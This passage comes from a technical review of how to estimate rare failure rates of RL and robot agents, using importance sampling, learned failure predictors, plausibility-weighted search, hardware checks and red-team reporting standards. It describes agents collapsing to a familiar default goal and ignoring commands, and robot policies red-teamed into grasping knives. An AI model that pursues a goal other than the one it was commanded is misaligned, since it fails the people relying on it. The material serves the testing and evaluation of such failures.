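| Distinguishing | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 80% |
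| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0% |

When 0.8% of tests fail, a tester who draws 100 tests at random has a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of finding no failures. The search finds about 40 failures in 100 runs, and each has a weight of 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.8%.

The standard error of random testing is √(0.008 × 0.992 / 100), or 0.89 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.8% failure rate. The standard error of the search is 0.02 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 0.098 percentage points, about nine times smaller. Random testing would need about 8,300 runs to match that precision.

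In the maze, the tester can build this proposal without learning. A program draws tests with the same frequencies as in use, and a shortest-path algorithm classifies each one as distinguishing or not. The tester keeps every distinguishing test and one in 99 of the others. This takes about 50 draws per kept test, but the agent runs only on the kept tests.

Results from the search algorithms in earlier sections are harder to correct. When ACCEL edits a layout or a language model writes an instruction, the tester usually can't calculate the probability of generating that test, so q(x) is unknown and the failures found can't be weighted. The search can still show which tests deserve more runs, and the tester can then build a separate proposal distribution that favors those tests and has known probabilities.

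### When the proposal misses failures

Suppose that mazes larger than any in the search make up another 0.5% of use, and that the agent always goes to the green box in them. The true failure rate is then 1.3%, but the search still estimates it at about 0.8%, with the same small standard error. Nothing in the results reveals the mistake. The weights should average 1 if the proposal covers everything, but here they average 0.995, a difference far too small to notice in 100 runs.

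One way to limit large importance weights is to mix the proposal q with the distribution in use, p, and sample from (1 − λ)q + λp, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this "defensive" mixture, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, to estimate the rates of rare errors in language models.

With λ = 0.1, the search reaches the large mazes in 0.05% of its runs, and each failure there gets a weight of 10. The estimate is unbiased again, but 100 runs have only a 5% chance of including a large maze. If they include one, that failure adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and warn that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal makes failures more frequent.

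### A predictor learned from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues adapted importance sampling to agents trained by reinforcement learning, using the same predictor as in their failure search described earlier.

1. During training, record each starting condition, the version of the agent and whether it failed. The version consists of the training iteration and, where it varies, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.
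2. Train a network f to predict failure from these records. Uesato and colleagues leave out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often.
3. Draw a starting condition x as it would occur in use, and accept it with probability √f(x). Repeat until one is accepted.
4. Run the finished agent on x. If it fails, count 1/√f(x).
5. Average these counts over all runs and multiply by Z, the average of √f over a large number of ordinary draws.

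The third step is rejection sampling, as in the maze, but with a prediction in place of the shortest-path program. It produces tests with probability q(x) = p(x)√f(x)/Z. The tester must be able to draw samples from p but doesn't need to compute p(x), because p(x) cancels in the weight p(x)/q(x) = Z/√f(x).

The square root gives the smallest variance. The variance of one weighted result is Σ p²f\*/q − μ², and the proposal affects only the first term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

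(Σ p√f\*)² ≤ (Σ p²f\*/q) · (Σ q)

Since Σ q = 1, the first factor on the right is at least as large as the left side, with equality when q is proportional to p√f\*. Intuitively, a test on which the agent fails 1% of the time adds only a hundredth as much to the rate as one on which it always fails, but its results also vary from run to run, so it should get a tenth as many runs rather than a hundredth.

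The predictor can be wrong without biasing the estimate. Suppose it predicts a failure probability of 64% on the distinguishing mazes and 0.04% on all others, when the true probabilities are 80% and 0. The acceptance probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.02, and Z is 0.0278. About 29% of the runs are on distinguishing mazes, and about 23 of every 100 runs fail. Weighting each failure by 0.035 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.8% again.

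### What the experiments found

In the driving experiment, the starting condition was the shape of a race track, described by 12 numbers, and the agent failed if it hit a wall. In the humanoid experiment, the starting condition was a standing pose, and the agent failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 meters.

Across five agents, the failure search described earlier needed a median of 198 times fewer runs than random testing in driving (range 65 to 250) and 3,100 times fewer in humanoid control (range 2,100 to 3,800). Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in driving and 61 times faster in humanoid control.

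A simpler method reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. On the humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, about a tenth as many as random testing. But it found no failures for one of the five agents, because an agent can learn to handle the conditions that once made it fail while still failing in others.

Uesato and colleagues compared methods of estimating the failure rate by how many runs each needs to come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts.

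| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The reductions in runs are much smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a failure, even though a true rate of 0.8% could be estimated as 0.27% or 2.4% and still count as accurate. Finding a single fall took a median of 33 runs, but estimating how often the humanoid falls took 15,000. An estimate has to cover all the common kinds of failure, not just one.

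The estimates can also help a developer choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents from different points in training. In 500,000 random runs, 36 of them never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Choosing by the predictor's estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as an average choice among the 36. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version was not a safe choice.

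### Do weaker versions fail in the same way?

The method relies on weaker versions of the agent failing in related ways. Uesato and colleagues explain this with a predictor of the form f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where θ is the agent's version. If only h changes during training, early failures reveal g, the relative difficulty of each test, and an error in h doesn't matter because it cancels in the weights. They acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

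The maze agent that wanders early in training and collapses only later could be such a case, though nobody has tested this. Suppose mazes with winding corridors make up 10% of use, and the predictor assigns them a failure probability of 64% and all others 0.01%. The final agent handles the winding corridors well and fails only on the distinguishing tests, which have short routes. Sampling with this predictor makes those tests 0.11% of the runs, compared with 1% in random testing. The chance of seeing no failure in 100 runs rises from 45% to 91%, and any failure that does occur gets a weight of 8.9. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is much less precise than the one from random testing.

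*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. It considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better model of the environment can make the agent fail less from incompetence but pursue the wrong goal more, because it plans more competently toward that goal.

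Results from robots also suggest that later versions can fail where earlier ones did not. In *RoboFollow* (2026), more fine-tuning of π0.5 raised its score on the basic tests from 86.4% to 93.6%, but lowered it on another set from 79.2% to 75.7%. The drop is small, and a third set improved from 31.5% to 37.8%. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that policies gradually lose general abilities as fine-tuning on one task continues, even at a lower learning rate. According to *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a late version can be more likely than an earlier one to succeed in a single attempt, but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. In each case, a predictor would have few early failures to learn from.

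Other evidence is more favorable to the assumption. In *PerturBot* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning with eight times as many demonstrations raised success by 18 points but hardly changed a measure of how much the policy relies on evidence about the task. When Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 25% to 100%, success on tests with swapped objects or new targets stayed at least 34 points below success on ordinary tasks. Policies trained on less data may therefore share the fallback, but the records would mix it with failures from lack of skill.

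A tester could separate collapse from other failures by training the predictor to predict only collapse. A run would count as collapse only if the agent took a direct route to another familiar goal while a solver could reach the commanded one. With the same weighting, the result would estimate the rate of collapse. This proposal helps only if earlier versions of the agent already collapsed on some of the same tests.

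He and colleagues train their predictor only on runs of the current policy, without using weaker versions. For default-goal collapse, this gives the right kind of failure, but the policy has to fail often enough for the predictor to learn. On LIBERO, where their starting policy failed 1.87% of the time, the predictor needed 40,000 additional scenes.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor as a safeguard. If random testing finds several failures, the tester uses the estimate from random testing, and otherwise the predictor's. This at most doubles the number of runs. It would catch the mistake in the maze example after several hundred runs, but it can't catch a collapse that is too rare for random testing to find.

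### Newer methods

Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to learn the proposal from the model's failures. They generate about 100,000 versions of a math problem by changing its names and numbers, at first drawing each value equally often. After each round, they shift the proposal toward the values that appeared in failures, using weights to correct for the current proposal. They repeat this ten times. The language models' errors were highly concentrated. In one problem, 86% of a model's failures occurred when a single quantity was 1.

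Kim and colleagues' best result was a 156-fold reduction in runs, but most gains were far smaller, and there was almost no gain where failures were spread out. Uesato and colleagues had ruled out the cross-entropy method for their humanoid because the humanoid failed too rarely to supply examples. The models Kim and colleagues tested failed more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, failed on 0.03% to 2.6% of the questions.

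This approach should work well for default-goal collapse if the collapse depends on a few commands or positions. However, the learned proposal samples each value independently. If an agent collapses under "key" when the ball is visible and under "box" when the ball is hidden, about half the runs would go to the two harmless combinations.

The method also aims at a proposal proportional to p·f\* instead of p√f\*. The two agree when every test either always or never fails, and Kim and colleagues come close to this by taking a majority vote over many answers. But if a partly collapsed agent fails on 81% of runs in half of the distinguishing tests and on 1% in the other half, the p·f\* proposal needs about three times as many runs as the p√f\* proposal for the same precision.

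Yang and colleagues study failures that arise from the agent's own randomness on a fixed test. They alter a language model's weights until a rare output becomes common, draw outputs from the altered model, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it. For events with probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random testing, even counting the training. The estimates are rough, with errors for events below 10⁻⁷ that stayed within a factor of about 16 on average in 95% of repeated attempts on the smaller model. The method could suit a language-model agent that falls back on its default goal once in a million runs of the same test, though the experiments used small models and simple events.

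*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a proposal that depends on the system's current state, which matters when disturbances occur throughout a run. The run's weight is then the product of the ratios from each step. If each of 30 steps contributes a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1, the weight can range from 0.04 to 17. A search that fixes the command and layout at the start avoids this spread, because each run's weight is a single ratio.

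*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that needs no proposal distribution. It estimates how likely each of a few hundred queries is to produce a bad output, fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extends the curve to a much larger number of queries. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The evaluation queries must come from the same distribution as the queries in use. The method also assumes that risk grows smoothly with the number of queries, which might not hold for collapse. If one maze in 100,000 is distinguishing and the agent fails there 80% of the time, a forecast from the ten riskiest of 1,000 random mazes would probably miss that failure.

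### Trials on a physical robot

Importance sampling is most attractive when it is hard to do many runs. He et al. used it on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, running 50 trials for each policy with object positions drawn from a mixture of risky and ordinary scenes. The estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.72% after further training (1.3% to 6.6%). These intervals don't include uncertainty about the learned predictor.

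They also report the effective sample size, a measure of how unevenly the weights are distributed:

N_eff = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²

The effective sample size was 12.4 for the 50 trials, so a few heavily weighted trials had a large influence on the estimate. This measure can be misleading when failures are rare. In the maze example, 100 runs have an effective sample size of about 51, yet they estimate the failure rate as precisely as 8,300 random runs, because the large weights all belong to tests that the agent passes. A tester should look at the weights of the failures separately.

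*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a stricter check, a bound on the estimate's error that holds at a stated confidence level for a finite number of runs. This bound still depends on using the right p. If distinguishing tests made up 0.1% of use instead of 1%, the same 40 failures in 100 runs would give an estimate of 0.08%. He et al. could calculate their weights because they had defined the pool of possible scenes themselves, and they note that such a pool may not match the conditions a physical robot will meet.

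## Judging representativeness when the conditions of use are unknown

Importance sampling requires knowing how likely each test is to occur in use. Nobody knows this for held-out goals, because there is no agreed list of what users will ask for. *DRED* (2024), which proposes a way to generate training layouts, notes that developers rarely know the true distribution even of layouts. The distribution of goals is harder still to know, because users adapt to the agent. If the maze agent keeps fetching the ball for people who asked for the key, they will stop asking for the key, and their logged commands will make it look as if nearly everyone wants the ball.

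### Do unlikely failures matter?

An unlikely failure can matter because it can reveal what the agent learned. A single test can distinguish an agent that follows commands from one that always goes to the ball. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against deliberately misleading inputs, treats robustness to such inputs as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. The strongest objection is that a failure in a bizarre maze may show only the limits of the agent's ability to follow commands, and every agent has such limits. Simplifying the test helps to settle this. A failure that persists in a plain room is strong evidence of what the agent learned, while one that disappears along with the odd features is evidence only about those features.

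Use may also change over time. If the maze agent moves to a building where people mostly want keys, situations that were rare will become common. But use changes in particular directions, not toward whichever situations an adversary finds hardest for the agent. Preparing for the worst case makes most sense if someone will deliberately look for failures, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

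Some failures are harmful enough to matter even if they are very rare. A robot that fetches the wrong toy once in a million runs is a nuisance, but one that fetches the wrong medicine equally often could kill someone. But anyone can imagine a harm large enough to justify any amount of testing, so an argument for testing for a rare failure still needs a rough upper limit on that failure's probability.

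Skeptics can also point out that enough searching will make any agent fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane too late for us to avoid a collision. Scoring by regret deals with this case, because no driver could have done better. The broader objection remains, since any agent of limited skill will also fail some tests that a better agent would pass.

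The layouts a search finds may never occur in use. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study an attack for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of it, even a rough one. A tester can apply the same standard to each failure by describing who would give that command in that room, and why. But an implausible failure may have the same cause as a plausible one that the search missed, so it is better to first reduce it to the simplest version that still fails, and discard it only if no plausible version fails.

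Finally, fixing unlikely failures can worsen ordinary performance. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, π0.5 did slightly worse on its default tasks after training on the scenes from the search. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for scenes in which robots behave dangerously, then added a monitor that stops the robot when it detects danger. On tasks not used to train the monitor, dangerous behavior fell from 98.3% to 46.7% of runs, but success on harmless tasks fell by 10 points. But in *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot further in the conditions where they expected it to do worst, and its success in ordinary conditions rose too.

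The dispute therefore depends largely on whether unlikely and likely failures have the same cause. If an agent still falls back on its default goal when the environment is reduced to a plain room, and another agent does not, the failure is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often it occurs. For other failures, the tester needs some idea of how plausible the test conditions are.

### Keeping the search close to plausible tests

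Lee and colleagues build plausibility into the score. Their adversary controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and it receives

- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s
- a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if the run ends without one, which is larger the further the run was from failing.

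Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the gap between the reward and the penalty is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more likely way to cause it. Lee and colleagues used the method to find near collisions between simulated aircraft with a prototype collision-avoidance system. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same method for testing systems at sea.

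In the maze, the adversary could place the objects one at a time, with the probability of each placement estimated from real rooms. A maze's score would be the sum of the log probabilities of its placements. Suppose the agent collapses equally often in two mazes. The first needs two placements with a probability of 0.1 each, so it scores 2 × ln 0.1 = −4.6. The second needs one placement with a probability of 0.1 and one with a probability of a millionth, so it scores −16.1. The search keeps the first maze because its score is higher.

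This method finds the most likely failure but doesn't estimate the failure rate, because a thousand unlikely mazes that cause failure can together occur more often than the most likely one. It also needs probabilities, and if a tester estimates them from a log, any command missing from the log gets a probability of zero and the search will never propose it. Every feasible command should get a small minimum probability to prevent this.

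A tester who doesn't know how probable different scenes are can penalize each scene for its distance from the nearest real one. Zhao and colleagues use a similar penalty. When their program has to repair a scene, they subtract the size of the repair from the feedback to the search. Their penalty discourages invalid scenes, not improbable ones, but a distance penalty would work in the same way.

A tester can also start from real examples. *DRED* assumes a limited sample of real layouts, generates new ones that resemble them, and chooses among them adaptively. For goals, a tester could show people photographs of the rooms, ask what they would want the robot to do, and search among their answers. People who have never used the robot are useful because they have not learned what to avoid asking. But even 1,000 answers may well miss a kind of task that fewer than about 0.3% of such people would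 ask for.

### The same finds under two assumptions

If no single distribution is credible, a tester can report the failure rate under several. Suppose all confirmed collapses in the maze occur under the commands "key" and "box" and depend on where the named object is. The tester divides all tests into four groups and runs the agent on 100 new tests drawn at random from each group. Estimating the failure rates from the cases the search found would overstate them.

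Assumption A comes from a log of current users, who nearly always ask for the ball. Assumption B describes a new building where people ask for the three objects about equally often and the rooms are more cluttered.

| Group of tests | Collapses in 100 runs | Share of use under A | Share of use under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command "ball" | 0 | 95% | 34% |
| Other object, in view and nearer than the ball | 2 | 4% | 30% |
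| Other object, in view but farther than the ball | 30 | 0.8% | 20% |
| Other object, around a corner | 80 | 0.2% | 16% |
| **Estimated collapse rate** | | **0.48%** | **19.4%** |

The estimate under A is 0.04 × 2% + 0.008 × 30% + 0.002 × 80% = 0.48%. The same runs give an estimate 40 times as high under B. The standard errors are only about 0.07 percentage points under A and 1.2 under B, so more runs would hardly narrow the gap. The tester would learn more by finding out what people will ask for.

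The tester can also use the table to narrow down what they need to know. If the developer will accept a collapse rate of at most 1%, the agent fails that standard once about 3% of its use resembles B. The tester then only has to judge whether use will reach that share, which is much easier than estimating the exact probability of every command.

### Forecasting failures from edited images

Even in plausible tests, a simulated robot may fail where a real one would not. Majumdar and colleagues used their method, RoboART, to try to predict which conditions would make a real robot policy fail, without first setting up those conditions.

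1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary runs, and have an image generator edit them to show a new condition, such as a person beside the table. The generator makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. Feed the edited images to the policy and record its internal representation of each one.
3. Measure how far each representation lies from the most similar representations of ordinary images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly.
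4. Forecast the success rate as 1 minus the share of anomalies.

Because both policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary runs, the researchers set the threshold so that about 35% of ordinary images counted as anomalies. If 90% of the images with a different table height were anomalies, the forecast success rate for that condition would be 10%.

The task was to grasp an object the operator selected. Majumdar and colleagues chose twelve conditions: three colors of light, three colors of table, four distracting objects, a person close by and a different table height. They ran each policy on the real robot at least 20 times per condition, for more than 500 trials. Some results were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person near the table made little difference. RoboART ranked these two conditions correctly.

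The rank correlation between forecast and actual results (1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relation) was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The forecast success rates were off by 0.10 and 0.19 on average. Majumdar and colleagues considered the larger error roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That seems generous, because chance variation in 20 trials would produce an average error of at most about 0.09. The reported settings were also among the best they tried, and they compared every setting with the same hardware trials, so the forecasts may be somewhat less accurate in new conditions.

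The forecasts were good enough to direct further training. The researchers collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where one policy was forecast to do worst. After training on these demonstrations, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other lights and table colors where it had no new data.

This is good evidence that edited images can rank changes in appearance for a grasping policy, but much weaker evidence about default-goal collapse, because none of the twelve conditions tested whether the robot follows an unfamiliar command. RoboART measures how unusual the scene is to the policy. If the maze agent receives the command "key" in a room where it has always gone to the ball, the room looks ordinary. An agent that ignores commands may represent the new command and the familiar one almost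 identically, and RoboART would then forecast normal success. RoboART also cannot detect changes that are invisible in the images, such as an object's weight. It forecasts how badly a condition affects the policy, not how often the condition will occur.

A later study from the same company, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. The researchers trained a video generator to show what a robot's cameras would see as it moves, so that a policy can complete a whole run inside generated video. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For their best policy, the generator correctly ranked four kinds of change by difficulty, and instructions to handle an unfamiliar object reduced performance the most. In a significant portion of the generated failures, the policy went to a more familiar object instead.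 For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it approached a banana.

This looks like default-goal collapse, predicted without a physical robot. But the behavior was observed in generated videos, and the comparison with hardware used success rates, which don't record where the arm went. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos. A tester would have to use the real robot to repeat runs like the one with the brush.

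### Testing a sample on the real system

Small hardware tests can confirm that a kind of failure is real. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* found that object shapes that cause failures in simulation also cause them on physical robots, for both a grasping policy and an insertion policy. Zhang and colleagues tested two policies that succeeded on three ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time on real arms. When they laid a knife on the target object or put cups in the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with 10 trials per task.

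Retesting only the failures found in simulation is not enough, because a simulator can also miss failures. Suppose the simulated agent collapses to its default goal on 1% of plausible tests. The tester runs 20 of those tests on the real robot, and it collapses on 16. The tester also runs 20 tests that the simulated agent passed, and the robot collapses on 1. The estimated real collapse rate is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 5% ≈ 5.8%, and most of it comes from tests that the simulated agent passed. One collapse in 20 gives only a very rough estimate, but without the second sample the tester would have reported about 0.8%.

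*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that agreement between forecasts and real results holds only for the policies and measures that researchers compared, and that an updated policy may reach states outside the data used to validate the forecasts. After further training to fix a collapse, a tester should therefore repeat the hardware sample as well as the search.

### Failures that several agents share

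Failures often transfer between agents, as earlier sections described for mazes and reworded instructions. A shared failure is probably not a quirk of one network, and it may well recur in the next version. But agents could share a failure because the test is impossible or because they all learned the same bias from similar data, and transfer alone does not distinguish these causes. It also does not show that the tested situation will occur in use.

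Zhang and colleagues measured transfer among six vision-language-action models. They placed a hazard, such as a knife, where a robot was likely to touch it, then adjusted its position until a particular model behaved dangerously. OpenVLA behaved dangerously in 38.7% of runs before any adjustment and in 45.9% after adjustment against OpenVLA itself. After adjustment against the other five models, the rate was 37.8% to 40.8%, almost no gain. On a related model, OpenVLA-OFT, the rate rose from 46.9% before adjustment to between 64.2% and 67.9% after adjustment against other models. The same search can thus find both weaknesses that are mostly specific to one model and weaknesses that are widely shared. These figures measure contact with hazards, not pursuit of a familiar goal, so they are only a rough guide to how collapses would transfer.

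For collapse, recording where the second agent goes is more informative. If it also goes to the ball when given the goal "key", and a solver reaches the key, the two agents probably acquired the same default from their data. If the second agent takes the key, the failure was avoidable. Lee and colleagues search directly for avoidable failures with a version of their method that runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when only the system under test fails.

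### What an empty search proves

A search that finds no failures supports conclusions only about the tests it could propose, the kinds of failure its score rewards, and the failure rates its budget could detect. Earlier sections showed that a search limited to the command "ball" would miss even a total collapse, as would a search using Zhao and colleagues' score. Lee and colleagues note that search methods generally cannot prove the absence of failures, while exhaustive methods can but have difficulty with large and complex systems.

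The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise cautions that finding no risks does not mean risks are low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies this by calculating how far one result can shift belief for a given number of tests. Above a certain failure rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, while below it, no ordinary benchmark of feasible size gives the required evidence of safety. This threshold rate falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of tests, n, increases.

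In random testing, an agent that fails on 1% of runs is ten times as likely to fail on a given run as one that fails on 0.1%, but the second agent is about 8,500 times as likely to complete 1,000 runs without a failure. If both agents were 1,000 times as reliable, the worse one would still be ten times as likely to fail on a given run, but the better one would be only 1.009 times as likely to complete 1,000 runs without a failure. Those clean runs would therefore be almost useless for telling the agents apart. The boundary, where one failure and 1,000 clean runs are equally strong evidence, is at a failure rate of about 0.26% for the worse agent. Kaur compared eight existing sets of tests with the boundary and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

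Kaur extends the analysis to adaptive searches, where the value of a result depends on how well the search separates safe from unsafe systems, not on how often it causes failures. A tester could measure this separation by running the same search on agents known to collapse, such as copies trained with "ball" as the command in nearly every run. If the search detects the collapse in a fraction s of these agents and never reports one in a sound agent, then finding no collapse is 1/(1 − s) times as likely with a sound agent as with a collapsed one.

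Suppose that before the search, the tester thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has such a collapse. If the search exposes 95% of the known cases, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it exposes only 30%, the chance is still 23%. Deliberately trained collapses may be easier to find than natural ones, so finding nothing may lower the chance by less than calculated here.

### What a report on the search should state

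*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) warns that without proper reporting, red-teaming can become a way to stamp a system as approved without disclosing what testers found or fixed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and lists thirteen ways in which their instructions differ. Some, for instance, ask for any harmful behavior, while others name a single risk. Two searches for default-goal collapse could differ as much, so a report should give enough detail for a reader to repeat the search and reweight its results:

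- **The agent.** Its version, the goals and scenes it trained on as far as the tester knows them, and what "held-out" means for the goals in the test.
- **The search space.** The commands and layout values that the search could change, their limits, any repair program, and the instructions given to people or models who proposed tests.
- **The score.** Its formula, its value for tests that the agent always fails, how the tester identified the default goals, and the reference solver's success rate.
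- **The budget.** The number of runs for the search, for reruns and for the solver, and the rule for stopping.
- **The finds.** For each group, the commanded goal, the goal the agent reached, a shrunken example and the results of fresh runs. The report should also count the candidates that failed each check.
- **The estimated rates.** The failure rate for each group of tests, the assumed distributions and their sources, and the mix of use at which the agent would no longer be acceptable.
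- **Results on the real system.** How the tester chose the sample, and the results for both simulated failures and simulated passes.
- **Sensitivity.** The share of known collapses that the same search exposed, which matters most if it found nothing in the agent under test.
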